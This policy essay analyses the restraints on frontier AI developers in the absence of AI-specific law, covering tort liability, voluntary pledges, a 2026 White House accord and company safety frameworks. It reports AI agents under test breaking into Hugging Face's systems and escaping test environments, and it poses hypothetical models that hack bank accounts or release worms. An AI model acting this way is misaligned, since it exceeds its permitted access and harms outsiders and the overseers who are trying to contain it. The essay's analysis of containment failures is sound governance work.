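# What restrains frontier AI developers when no AI-specific regulation applies

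## What "no regulation" means and how to judge it

A frontier AI developer is one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law-review article by Ramakrishnan, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, several of which work closely with cloud-computing suppliers such as Amazon and Microsoft. Together these companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on models that can write software, assist research and, increasingly, act as agents that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision.

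Governments have begun to regulate frontier AI developers, often through things they can measure, such as how much computing went into a model or whether the company ran a test or published a document. Critics object that these measures track danger poorly. A common defence is that an imperfect rule is still better than no regulation, but that depends on what happens without regulation. Developers that no AI law covers still face many restraints. Injured people can sue them, and officials can use older statutes against them. They may have made public promises or written their own safety policies. Their insurers, investors, customers and staff can also penalise carelessness.

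### The harms and who pays for them

Concern about frontier AI centres on misuse by people, loss of control over a model, and large accidents. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) illustrates each with an invented case. In the misuse case, a company releases a model without carefully checking what criminals could do with it, and a criminal uses it to build a computer worm that causes millions of dollars of damage. In the loss-of-control case, a user asks a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. In the accident case, researchers testing a model's abilities before release prompt it to write a worm, which escapes through a flaw in the test environment and spreads to millions of machines.

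An event can fit more than one of these descriptions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was both a testing accident and a loss of control. Harms can also be much larger. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, is aimed at risks on the scale of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

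Developers have their own reasons to avoid such events, which drive away customers and can damage the company directly. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents also compromised the company's own infrastructure. But most of the loss from a large accident would fall on strangers. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who decide to carry out an activity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, expresses the same idea without using the term when it objects that people who rely on internet-connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

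Suppose, to use invented figures, that a further round of containment tests costs $20 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The tests avert an expected loss of $100 million, five times their cost. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, the tests save it an expected $10 million, which is less than they cost, so a company that considers only its own finances will skip them. In general, a precaution that costs *c* and lowers the probability of a loss *H* by an amount *d* is worth taking for society when *c* is less than *d* × *H*. It pays the developer only when *c* is less than *s* × *d* × *H*, where *s* is the share of the loss that the developer bears. Such a company will skip precautions whose cost falls between these two amounts, although they are worth taking for society. To the extent that lawsuits, insurance premiums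 and lost customers restrain developers, they do so by raising *s*.

Competition also widens the gap between a developer's interests and society's. If testing delays a release by a month, some sales go to a rival. The developer counts those sales as a cost of testing, but society loses much less because the customers still get a model from another company. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that one company's poor practices can spread, because they weaken its competitors' incentive to be careful.

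Developers do not capture all the benefits of their work either. Ramakrishnan gives these external benefits real weight and argues for a liability standard that accounts for them. Charging developers for every harm when they capture only part of the benefit could lead to too little AI. This is a fair objection when the decision is whether to build and release a model at all, but it is much weaker when the decision is whether to run an inexpensive containment test that causes little delay.

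### Proxy-based rules and the baseline

A proxy-based rule is a legal requirement tied to something measurable that stands in for danger. SB 53 uses two such proxies. The first is the amount of computing used to train a model. The Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, including later fine-tuning, though this total is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The second is a document, the safety framework that large frontier developers must write, implement and publish, according to the bill summary carried by CalMatters. Officials can easily check that the document exists, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the company manages its risks well.

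Even people who want frontier AI governed know the weakness of such stand-ins. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many model thresholds predated "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main run. Those thresholds would have missed some models plainly at the frontier. Ball would rather regulate the company as a whole than each model.

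The baseline for comparison with proxy-based rules is the set of restraints that would act on a frontier developer if no law written specifically for AI safety applied to it. This counterfactual removes AI safety statutes but keeps all other law. Ball wrote in 2025 that AI was on course to spread through much of the world with "very few tailored governance mechanisms", but the law that is not tailored to AI is extensive.

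Its broadest part is tort law, the civil law under which people sue for wrongful harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that everyone has a general duty under tort law to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. A company owes that duty to anyone it foreseeably puts at risk, including people who have never been its customers. The duty applies to new technologies without new legislation.

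Consumer-protection law forbids businesses to mislead the public, including about safety. Computer-crime law punishes unauthorised access to computer systems, so it covers a criminal who uses a model to break in. It is harder to apply when an AI agent breaks in without any human intending it, because these offences usually require intent. Securities law penalises false statements to investors, which would cover a company that lied to them about its testing.

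Officials already use this general law against AI companies. In 2025, the California Attorney General issued advisories reminding businesses that develop, sell or use AI of their obligations under existing state law. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence (failure to take reasonable care), strict liability (responsibility for harm regardless of care) and public nuisance, none of which requires an AI statute. The state is seeking damages, court orders and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

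### Hard cases at the boundary

Some restraints are hard to classify as general or AI-specific law, and pledges made under government pressure are the hardest. In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that explicitly barred mandatory licensing of AI models (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). The Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the department most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which govern a wide range of sensitive goods and technology, and notes that nobody had enforced export controls against access to an AI model before. The Center for American Progress concludes that the administration's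 framework for frontier models is now voluntary "in name only".

A pledge that a developer signs under threat of export controls still belongs to the baseline, as does the threat itself, because export-control law exists for other reasons and would remain in force if every AI statute were repealed. A standing rule that explicitly listed AI models would fall outside the baseline. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, since rescinded, did this when it briefly put model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on the control list. But when a company keeps a promise to a government that can switch off its products, its conduct is only weak evidence of what promises achieve on their own.

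California's suit over the Hugging Face breach is easier to classify, because Attorney General Rob Bonta brought it under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which legislators did not write with AI in mind. The remedy is harder to classify. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. Such an order could amount to a set of AI safety rules for one company, but it would still belong to the baseline because the court would have derived it from general law after a harm. However, California's unfair-competition law lets plaintiffs treat a breach of another statute as the unlawful practice, and any claim that relied on a breach of SB 53 would fall outside the baseline because SB 53 is specific to AI.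 OpenAI responds that it has been singled out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

A third kind of law mentions AI but changes very little. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, enacted through a bill called AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The definition of the baseline, read literally, might exclude this section. But the section requires no tests, documents or precautions, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) stresses that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. The committee knew of no defendant who had won with the forbidden argument. Air Canada tried a similar one in British Columbia, telling a tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The airline lost and had to pay the passenger,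 Jake Moffatt, $812.02 in damages and fees. Business groups feared that the bill would also shut out evidence about causation and foreseeability, but the enacted text expressly lets defendants present it. Without the section, a developer would regain one weak argument and owe the same duty of care, so lawsuits to which the section applies can count as evidence about the baseline.

### Reading evidence from a mixed system

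As of December 2026, California, New York and the European Union have frontier AI laws, so the world is not at the baseline of no AI-specific regulation. Almost everything developers did in 2026 was subject to a mixture of general law, private pressure and AI-specific rules, whose effects are hard to separate. A company that publishes its safety framework may be acting from conviction, from concern for its reputation, or because SB 53 requires publication.

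Good conduct in 2026 therefore tends to make the baseline look better than it would be. Failures are more informative, since an accident that happened with these laws in force would probably have been at least as likely without them. However, legal duties can displace voluntary effort: a company that once did more may settle for the legal minimum. Where that has happened, conduct in 2026 makes the baseline look worse than it would be. Evidence from before SB 53 avoids most of these distortions, but it concerns less capable models.

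### Assurance, deterrence and compensation

Assurance means justified confidence that a developer's systems will not cause a given harm, on grounds that outsiders can check. A developer may be careful, and right about its models, while nobody outside has good reason to believe it. The public then has safety without assurance, and cannot tell whether the developer is careful or has been careless and lucky so far.

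Deterrence and compensation can each occur without assurance. If a company adds a month of containment tests because its lawyers fear a lawsuit, the law has deterred carelessness, but outsiders may never hear of the tests or their results. Moffatt received compensation, but the payment gave the next passenger no reason to trust the chatbot. An independent auditor could provide assurance by examining a developer's containment before a risky experiment and publishing the findings. The six companies that signed a safety accord with the White House in September 2026 have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. How much assurance this provides will depend on what the auditors may see and publish.

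These aims can conflict. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, even though society depends heavily on developers to find them. A company's own study of a danger may later help a plaintiff prove that the company knew about it. So a mechanism can deter some carelessness while also reducing what outsiders know about the risks.

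Four questions help to establish how much assurance a restraint gives:

1. What does it let outsiders observe?
2. How large is the incentive compared with the harm?
3. Does it act before or after the harm?
4. Which developers does it reach, and can they leave?

Observation matters to nearly every other restraint because insurers cannot price a risk they don't know about, and customers cannot punish it. The California suit suggests that even a state with subpoena powers can struggle to observe what a developer does. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents and answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the breach and has engaged constructively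 with the attorney general's office.

The size of an incentive matters only in comparison with the harm. A $1 billion penalty is a strong reason to prevent a $1 billion accident but a weak one to prevent an accident a thousand times larger. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a court cannot collect more than a company has, so beyond that point a larger disaster costs the developer nothing extra. In the notation above, *s* shrinks as *H* grows.

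How much a restraint's timing matters depends partly on whether money can repair the damage. A lawsuit comes after the harm, but it can still influence conduct beforehand if the developer expects to be sued and takes the prospect seriously. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that several years, sometimes decades, can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and frontier models change within months. A check made just before a model's public release may also come after the harm, because a worm could already have escaped during testing.

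Tort law reaches any developer that negligently injures someone within a court's jurisdiction. A developer can narrow its duties to customers by contract, but it cannot opt out of tort law. The White House accord covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), but no Chinese developer. A signatory that left would be breaking a promise, but it would not be acting illegally. The companies with most to gain from leaving are those that precautions hold back most, such as a developer racing to catch up, so an arrangement that binds only willing members may give the least assurance about the developers that most need restraint.

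## Pledges made to governments

Since 2023, governments have repeatedly asked frontier AI developers to promise publicly that they will test, secure and monitor their models. These voluntary commitments carry no legal penalty of their own, although consumer-protection law can punish a company that misleads the public about its practices. Some of the promised precautions cost money or delay a release, so a developer under competitive pressure has a reason to drop them quietly.

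### What gives a pledge force

Suppose keeping a pledge costs a company *c* and brings it a benefit *b*, such as fewer break-ins on its own systems. If the company breaks the pledge, outsiders find out with probability *p*, and it loses *L* as customers leave, staff resign or officials turn hostile. A company that considers only its own finances will keep the pledge when *c* is less than *b* + *p* × *L*.

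In an invented example, a company has promised to keep a safety team that costs $30 million a year and saves it $10 million. If it broke the promise and was exposed, it would lose $500 million. With a 2 per cent chance of exposure, the team is worth $20 million to the company, which does better by breaking its promise. With a 10 per cent chance, the team is worth $60 million and the company keeps it.

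Specific wording raises *p*, the chance that a breach is detected, because people can't notice a breach unless they know what would count as one. A deadline also raises *p* by setting the date after which unfinished work breaks the pledge. Outsiders also need some way to check, such as access to the company or a document that it has to publish. Finally, there must be a penalty for breaking the pledge, *L*. Since *p* and *L* multiply, a severe penalty has little effect when breaches are almost impossible to detect.

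American law already sets a similar standard for some agreements with companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can demand safeguards when a foreign investor buys into an American business. Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the committee, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the law requires agreements on these safeguards to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

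A joint pledge can also help companies that want to be careful but fear their rivals will not be. If each developer would delay a release for testing as long as the others did too, a shared promise may allow them all to delay. But each company needs to be able to tell whether the others have done so.

### The 2023 and 2024 commitments

In July 2023 the Biden White House secured eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to help people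 identify AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

Much of the three-page text was too vague for anyone to identify a breach. For example, companies committed "generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children without saying what would count as doing so. Most of the promises had no deadline, since they were to last until regulation covered the same issues. The White House created no system for monitoring compliance, and a company that failed to keep its promises risked little beyond embarrassment.

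The July 2023 version of the pledge covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company slightly behind the leaders could therefore have released one model after another without the pledge ever applying. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. These commitments did better on two of the tests. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set out which capabilities the company considered dangerous and how it would respond to them. Anyone could check whether a company had published it. Around the deadline, about a dozen of the 20 had published a framework, although xAI's was only a draft.

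The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds in their frameworks. This mattered far more than a promise to publish a document, and keeping it could be very expensive. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, so outsiders had little chance of detecting a breach.

### How companies scored on the 2023 pledges

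To score the 2023 signatories on what they had done, Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For instance, they split the commitment on societal risks into four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, takes steps to advance privacy, and takes steps to protect children.

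The researchers then looked for evidence in what each company had published about itself up to 31 December 2024. They used an AI search tool to find extra documents, which they read themselves. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company received a point only if its own public documents showed that it had met the indicator.

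OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Anthropic followed with 80.0 per cent, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7 per cent, and Nvidia 50.0. Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 36.7 per cent. Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, with 13.3 per cent. The mean was 53.3 per cent and the median 50.0.

The top six companies were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and averaged 74.4 per cent, against 40.7 for the other ten. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0 per cent and the September group 44.6. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's existing business practices better. If so, the high scores may be weak evidence that signing had an effect.

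Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17 per cent. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can often train away its safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, but each met only two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting threats from insiders. One passage in the paper gives the average as 22.9 per cent, but the individual companies' scores fit only the 17 per cent in the abstract.

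Reporting on what a model can do was much more common. All 16 companies did it, and the researchers point out that the market rewards it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Companies averaged 34.4 per cent on the commitment to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, and eight scored zero. The highest average, 92.2 per cent, was for identifying AI-generated audio and images, but eight companies received the points automatically because they made no models that generate either. The other eight still averaged 83.9 per cent.

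This pattern is roughly what the inequality above predicts. Companies would advertise their models' abilities even without a pledge, because *b* already exceeds *c*. Protecting weights against a determined thief is expensive, and outsiders can rarely see whether a company has done it. However, secrecy could also explain some of the low scores, because a company may hide the details of its defences to make them harder to defeat.

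The study therefore measures disclosure rather than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that protected its model weights well but didn't disclose it would have scored zero on weight security. Scores could also be too high, because the researchers excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses, and gave credit for a constructive step even when the company also undermined it. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

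A high disclosure score guarantees little about a company's safety. OpenAI scored highest in the study, at 83 per cent, yet its test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in does not contradict the score, which covered evidence from before 2025 and had no indicator for whether a company could contain its agents during a test.

### The September 2026 accord

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Trump White House responded with another voluntary pledge. On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen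 Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, now part of SpaceX.

Of the six companies, all but xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but not this time, even though Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed on the text. The companies that the accord was supposed to restrain largely wrote it. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg had the idea at a state dinner the week before the lunch and circulated the draft.

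webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the one-page document, which sets out "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls should monitor models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. They should cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
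2. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator should make its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

This design is sensible on paper. The first layer covers training as well as deployment, whereas the 2023 commitments focused on making products safe before public release. The board committee lets auditors report to someone other than the managers whose work they are examining. But Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had promised to.

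Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Martin objects that the wording also commits the companies to very little, because they only "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. A government lawyer would strike both words from a binding agreement because they make a breach impossible to prove. This criticism is slightly too harsh, because the document ends with a statement that each company is "committed to doing this". The larger problem is that the text includes no deadline and no explanation of what "this" requires in practice.

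The companies set some deadlines on 3 December 2026, when they met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the new deadlines. The right-hand column below shows what these deadlines leave open.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed | What remains undefined |
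|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size, and whether it can stop a test or a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor may see and publish, and when it must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How strict a minimum standard must be |
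| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | What happens if the review is unfavourable |

The deadlines are an improvement, because by New Year's Day anyone will be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor, but they mostly concern setting up teams and procedures. A company could count as having hired an auditor whether it hired a firm to spend a week reading its policies or brought in embedded assessors, outside evaluators with continuing, staff-like access. Only embedded assessors would be likely to notice agents escaping a test environment. The companies also only "aim to" hold the board review, the one step at which directors would have to confront a bad result, according to the White House wording carried by The Jerusalem Post.

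The Paris Call of November 2026 and the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are too recent to provide evidence about how companies behave afterwards. The same four tests apply to them.

### Voluntary pledges backed by state power

Some cooperation with governments is voluntary only in form. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it encourages developers to give the federal government early access to their models but does not require it. Under the process described in Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models had strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then let the government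 examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials had until 1 August to work out the details.

Export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order and before that timetable had run out. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

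OpenAI then confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, reports that OpenAI did not want this to become "the long-term default" but considered it the best way to work with the administration towards wider access.

The order could not have compelled either company. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute, and that the courts would have blocked any attempt. But export-control law already gave officials a way to take a product off the market. A developer could challenge an export-control order in court, but it might lose weeks of sales before a ruling. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason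 to think that refusing a request could lead to such an order.

This kind of leverage makes *L* very large in the inequality. Whether it makes the public safer depends on what officials ask for. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finalised its framework for reviewing models in early August but declined to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which tests a model has to pass, or whether officials apply the same standard to every company.

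Officials may also use their leverage for purposes unrelated to safety. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action against Anthropic arbitrary and suggests that it had more to do with a long-running feud over limits on military use of the company's models. That is speculation, but it is hard to rule out without published criteria. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argues that a supposedly voluntary testing programme had become a compulsory approval system in practice.

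The checks can also come too late. The order provided for access in the weeks before a release, but the Hugging Face breach happened during testing. This was only weeks after the government had shown that it could keep a model off the market.

### The arguments over voluntary pledges

Supporters of voluntary pledges value their speed. Zuckerberg's idea became a signed accord in about a week, while Congress remained deadlocked on AI legislation. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had already "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier report by a congressional AI task force. A law based on that report might also have become outdated.

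Their second argument is that voluntary measures are flexible. Wang and colleagues, who also criticise the 2023 pledges, acknowledge that such measures let companies try different approaches, focus on things other than reducing their legal risk, and follow one set of practices in several countries. This flexibility is useful while nobody yet knows the best way to test an AI agent. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomes the accord for setting out a path towards a standard for self-regulation. He calls it "in many ways a positive step" but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

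The people involved disagree about whether the accord is enough. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's text is compatible with Amodei's view, since it says that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense. On this reading, a voluntary period would show which controls work before Congress makes them compulsory.

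Critics reply that the accord does not change the companies' incentives. Martin distinguishes whether leading developers should slow down to work on safety from whether they will. Even an executive who sincerely believes they should has limited money, staff and computing power. In Martin's view, shifting these resources from capabilities to safety makes business sense only when extra safety work is at least as profitable as extra capabilities work, and nothing in the accord makes it so. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Rugaber and colleagues quote, wants legal liability and regulation instead.

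The defenders' case is strongest on the choice of methods, because a legislature that prescribed one containment test in 2026 could easily have locked in a bad one. But flexibility about methods does not justify leaving out deadlines, publication or access for auditors. A company could choose its own tests and still have to publish the results by a certain date. The argument from speed is also weaker than it looks. The companies took nine weeks after the signing to agree on their first deadlines, and nobody has set a date for the first audit to finish.

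### Lessons from chemicals and nuclear power

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves after major accidents. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the American chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. In the early years, companies assessed their own compliance, with no outside inspectors or explicit penalties for falling short.

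In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared toxic emissions from the plants of members and non-members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, adjusting for plant size and type of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, and after the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit sanctions, because poor performers can benefit from the group's reputation without improving.

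Two later studies, published by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran in 2013, found that Responsible Care increased toxic pollution at participating plants but reduced accidents. A plausible explanation is that an explosion harms the company's own plant and workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If that is right, pledges work better when the company already bears much of the harm. The AI accidents that cause most concern would mainly hurt outsiders, so they resemble pollution more than a plant explosion.

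King and Lenox could detect the problem only because a 1986 federal law required plants to report their toxic releases publicly. Without that law, researchers would have had to rely on what the companies chose to disclose, as Wang and colleagues did with AI. If no AI-specific regulation applies, no law would require developers to report how often their agents escape from tests, so a failure like Responsible Care's could go unnoticed for years.

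The American nuclear industry had more success. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, regularly spend weeks inspecting each site. INPO grades the plants and discusses the results with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it. Those colleagues have a strong reason to care because another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them, which is why Rees's 1994 history of the institute is called *Hostages of Each Other*.

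Peer pressure did not work on its own, however. For years INPO warned Philadelphia Electric about poor standards at its Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. The industry's mutual insurer also gave operators a financial reason to cooperate by considering INPO's evaluations when it set premiums.

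Safety at American nuclear plants improved greatly over the following two decades, but the regulator was also tightening its oversight, so the improvement cannot all be credited to INPO. INPO's detailed reports were confidential, which probably encouraged frankness but gave the public little direct assurance. The four layers of the 2026 accord borrow some of INPO's methods, especially outside inspection and reports to senior leaders. But INPO was backed by a regulator that had its own inspectors and could close a plant, and frontier AI developers would face no such regulator at the baseline.

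## Safety frameworks that companies write for themselves

In the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised to test their models but did not say what they would do about a bad result. The safety frameworks that followed should fill that gap. In its strictest form, a framework commits the company to add a specified safeguard or stop if a model can do a specified dangerous thing.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve describe measures against misuse of a released model, some form of accountability and a way of updating the document. Eleven cover protecting model weights from theft. Nine set capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous ability at which the company calls for stronger safeguards,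 and nine give conditions for holding back a release. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to tests meant to bring out a model's full capabilities.

Every company kept the right to change its framework, and Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI gave no conditions for halting development. METR checked only whether a framework included each element, so a weak clause counted as much as a strong one.

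### From a dangerous capability to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how the parts fit together. Version 2, dated April 2025, takes a model through six steps:

1. OpenAI chooses which capabilities to track. There are three: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, approves an account of how each could lead to severe harm. Anyone can read the list and the criteria behind it.
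2. The company sets two thresholds for each capability. "High" means that a model significantly increases an existing danger, for example by giving novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. "Critical" means that it creates a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. These definitions are also public.
3. Staff test the model. They run automated tests on a version that rarely refuses requests, to estimate what a determined attacker could get from it, and may add slower studies by human experts. OpenAI decides whether to bring in outside testers. It publishes results for major releases but may summarise or redact them.
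4. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It receives a report on the tests but also uses its own judgement, so the scores do not settle the matter. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and the group's recommendation. The public sees whatever reasoning OpenAI publishes.
5. The company applies safeguards. A High model needs security controls during development and protection against misuse before release. A Critical model needs safeguards throughout development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified them. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI publishes a description of them, again subject to redaction.
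6. OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group only makes a recommendation, which the leadership can reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Everyone notices a release, but outsiders usually learn of a decision to hold a model back only if the company announces it or somebody leaks it.

The third step in the sequence leaves a gap, because test results trigger the stronger safeguards, but a sufficiently capable agent can cause harm during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

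### Vague thresholds and private judgements

OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance". Anthropic's comparable threshold, in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. Neither phrase contains a measurable quantity, so competent experts could study the same results and disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold.

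Some of this vagueness is unavoidable. Nobody can run a realistic trial of whether a model helps terrorists, and a fixed benchmark score may stop reflecting the danger as models change. OpenAI usefully compares a model's help with that of the tools that existed in 2021. Without this fixed baseline, the standard would loosen every year as people got used to more capable AI.

Vagueness about safeguards is harder to defend. OpenAI's framework requires it to "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a High model before releasing it, but does not specify how much risk may remain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, welcomes the framework's coverage of misaligned models used inside the company, but objects that the safeguard sections specify no level of assurance and so leave the framework without "much of a commitment".

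The framework also covers only very large disasters. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An accident that killed 500 people would not qualify, although it would be ten times the size at which SB 53 applies.

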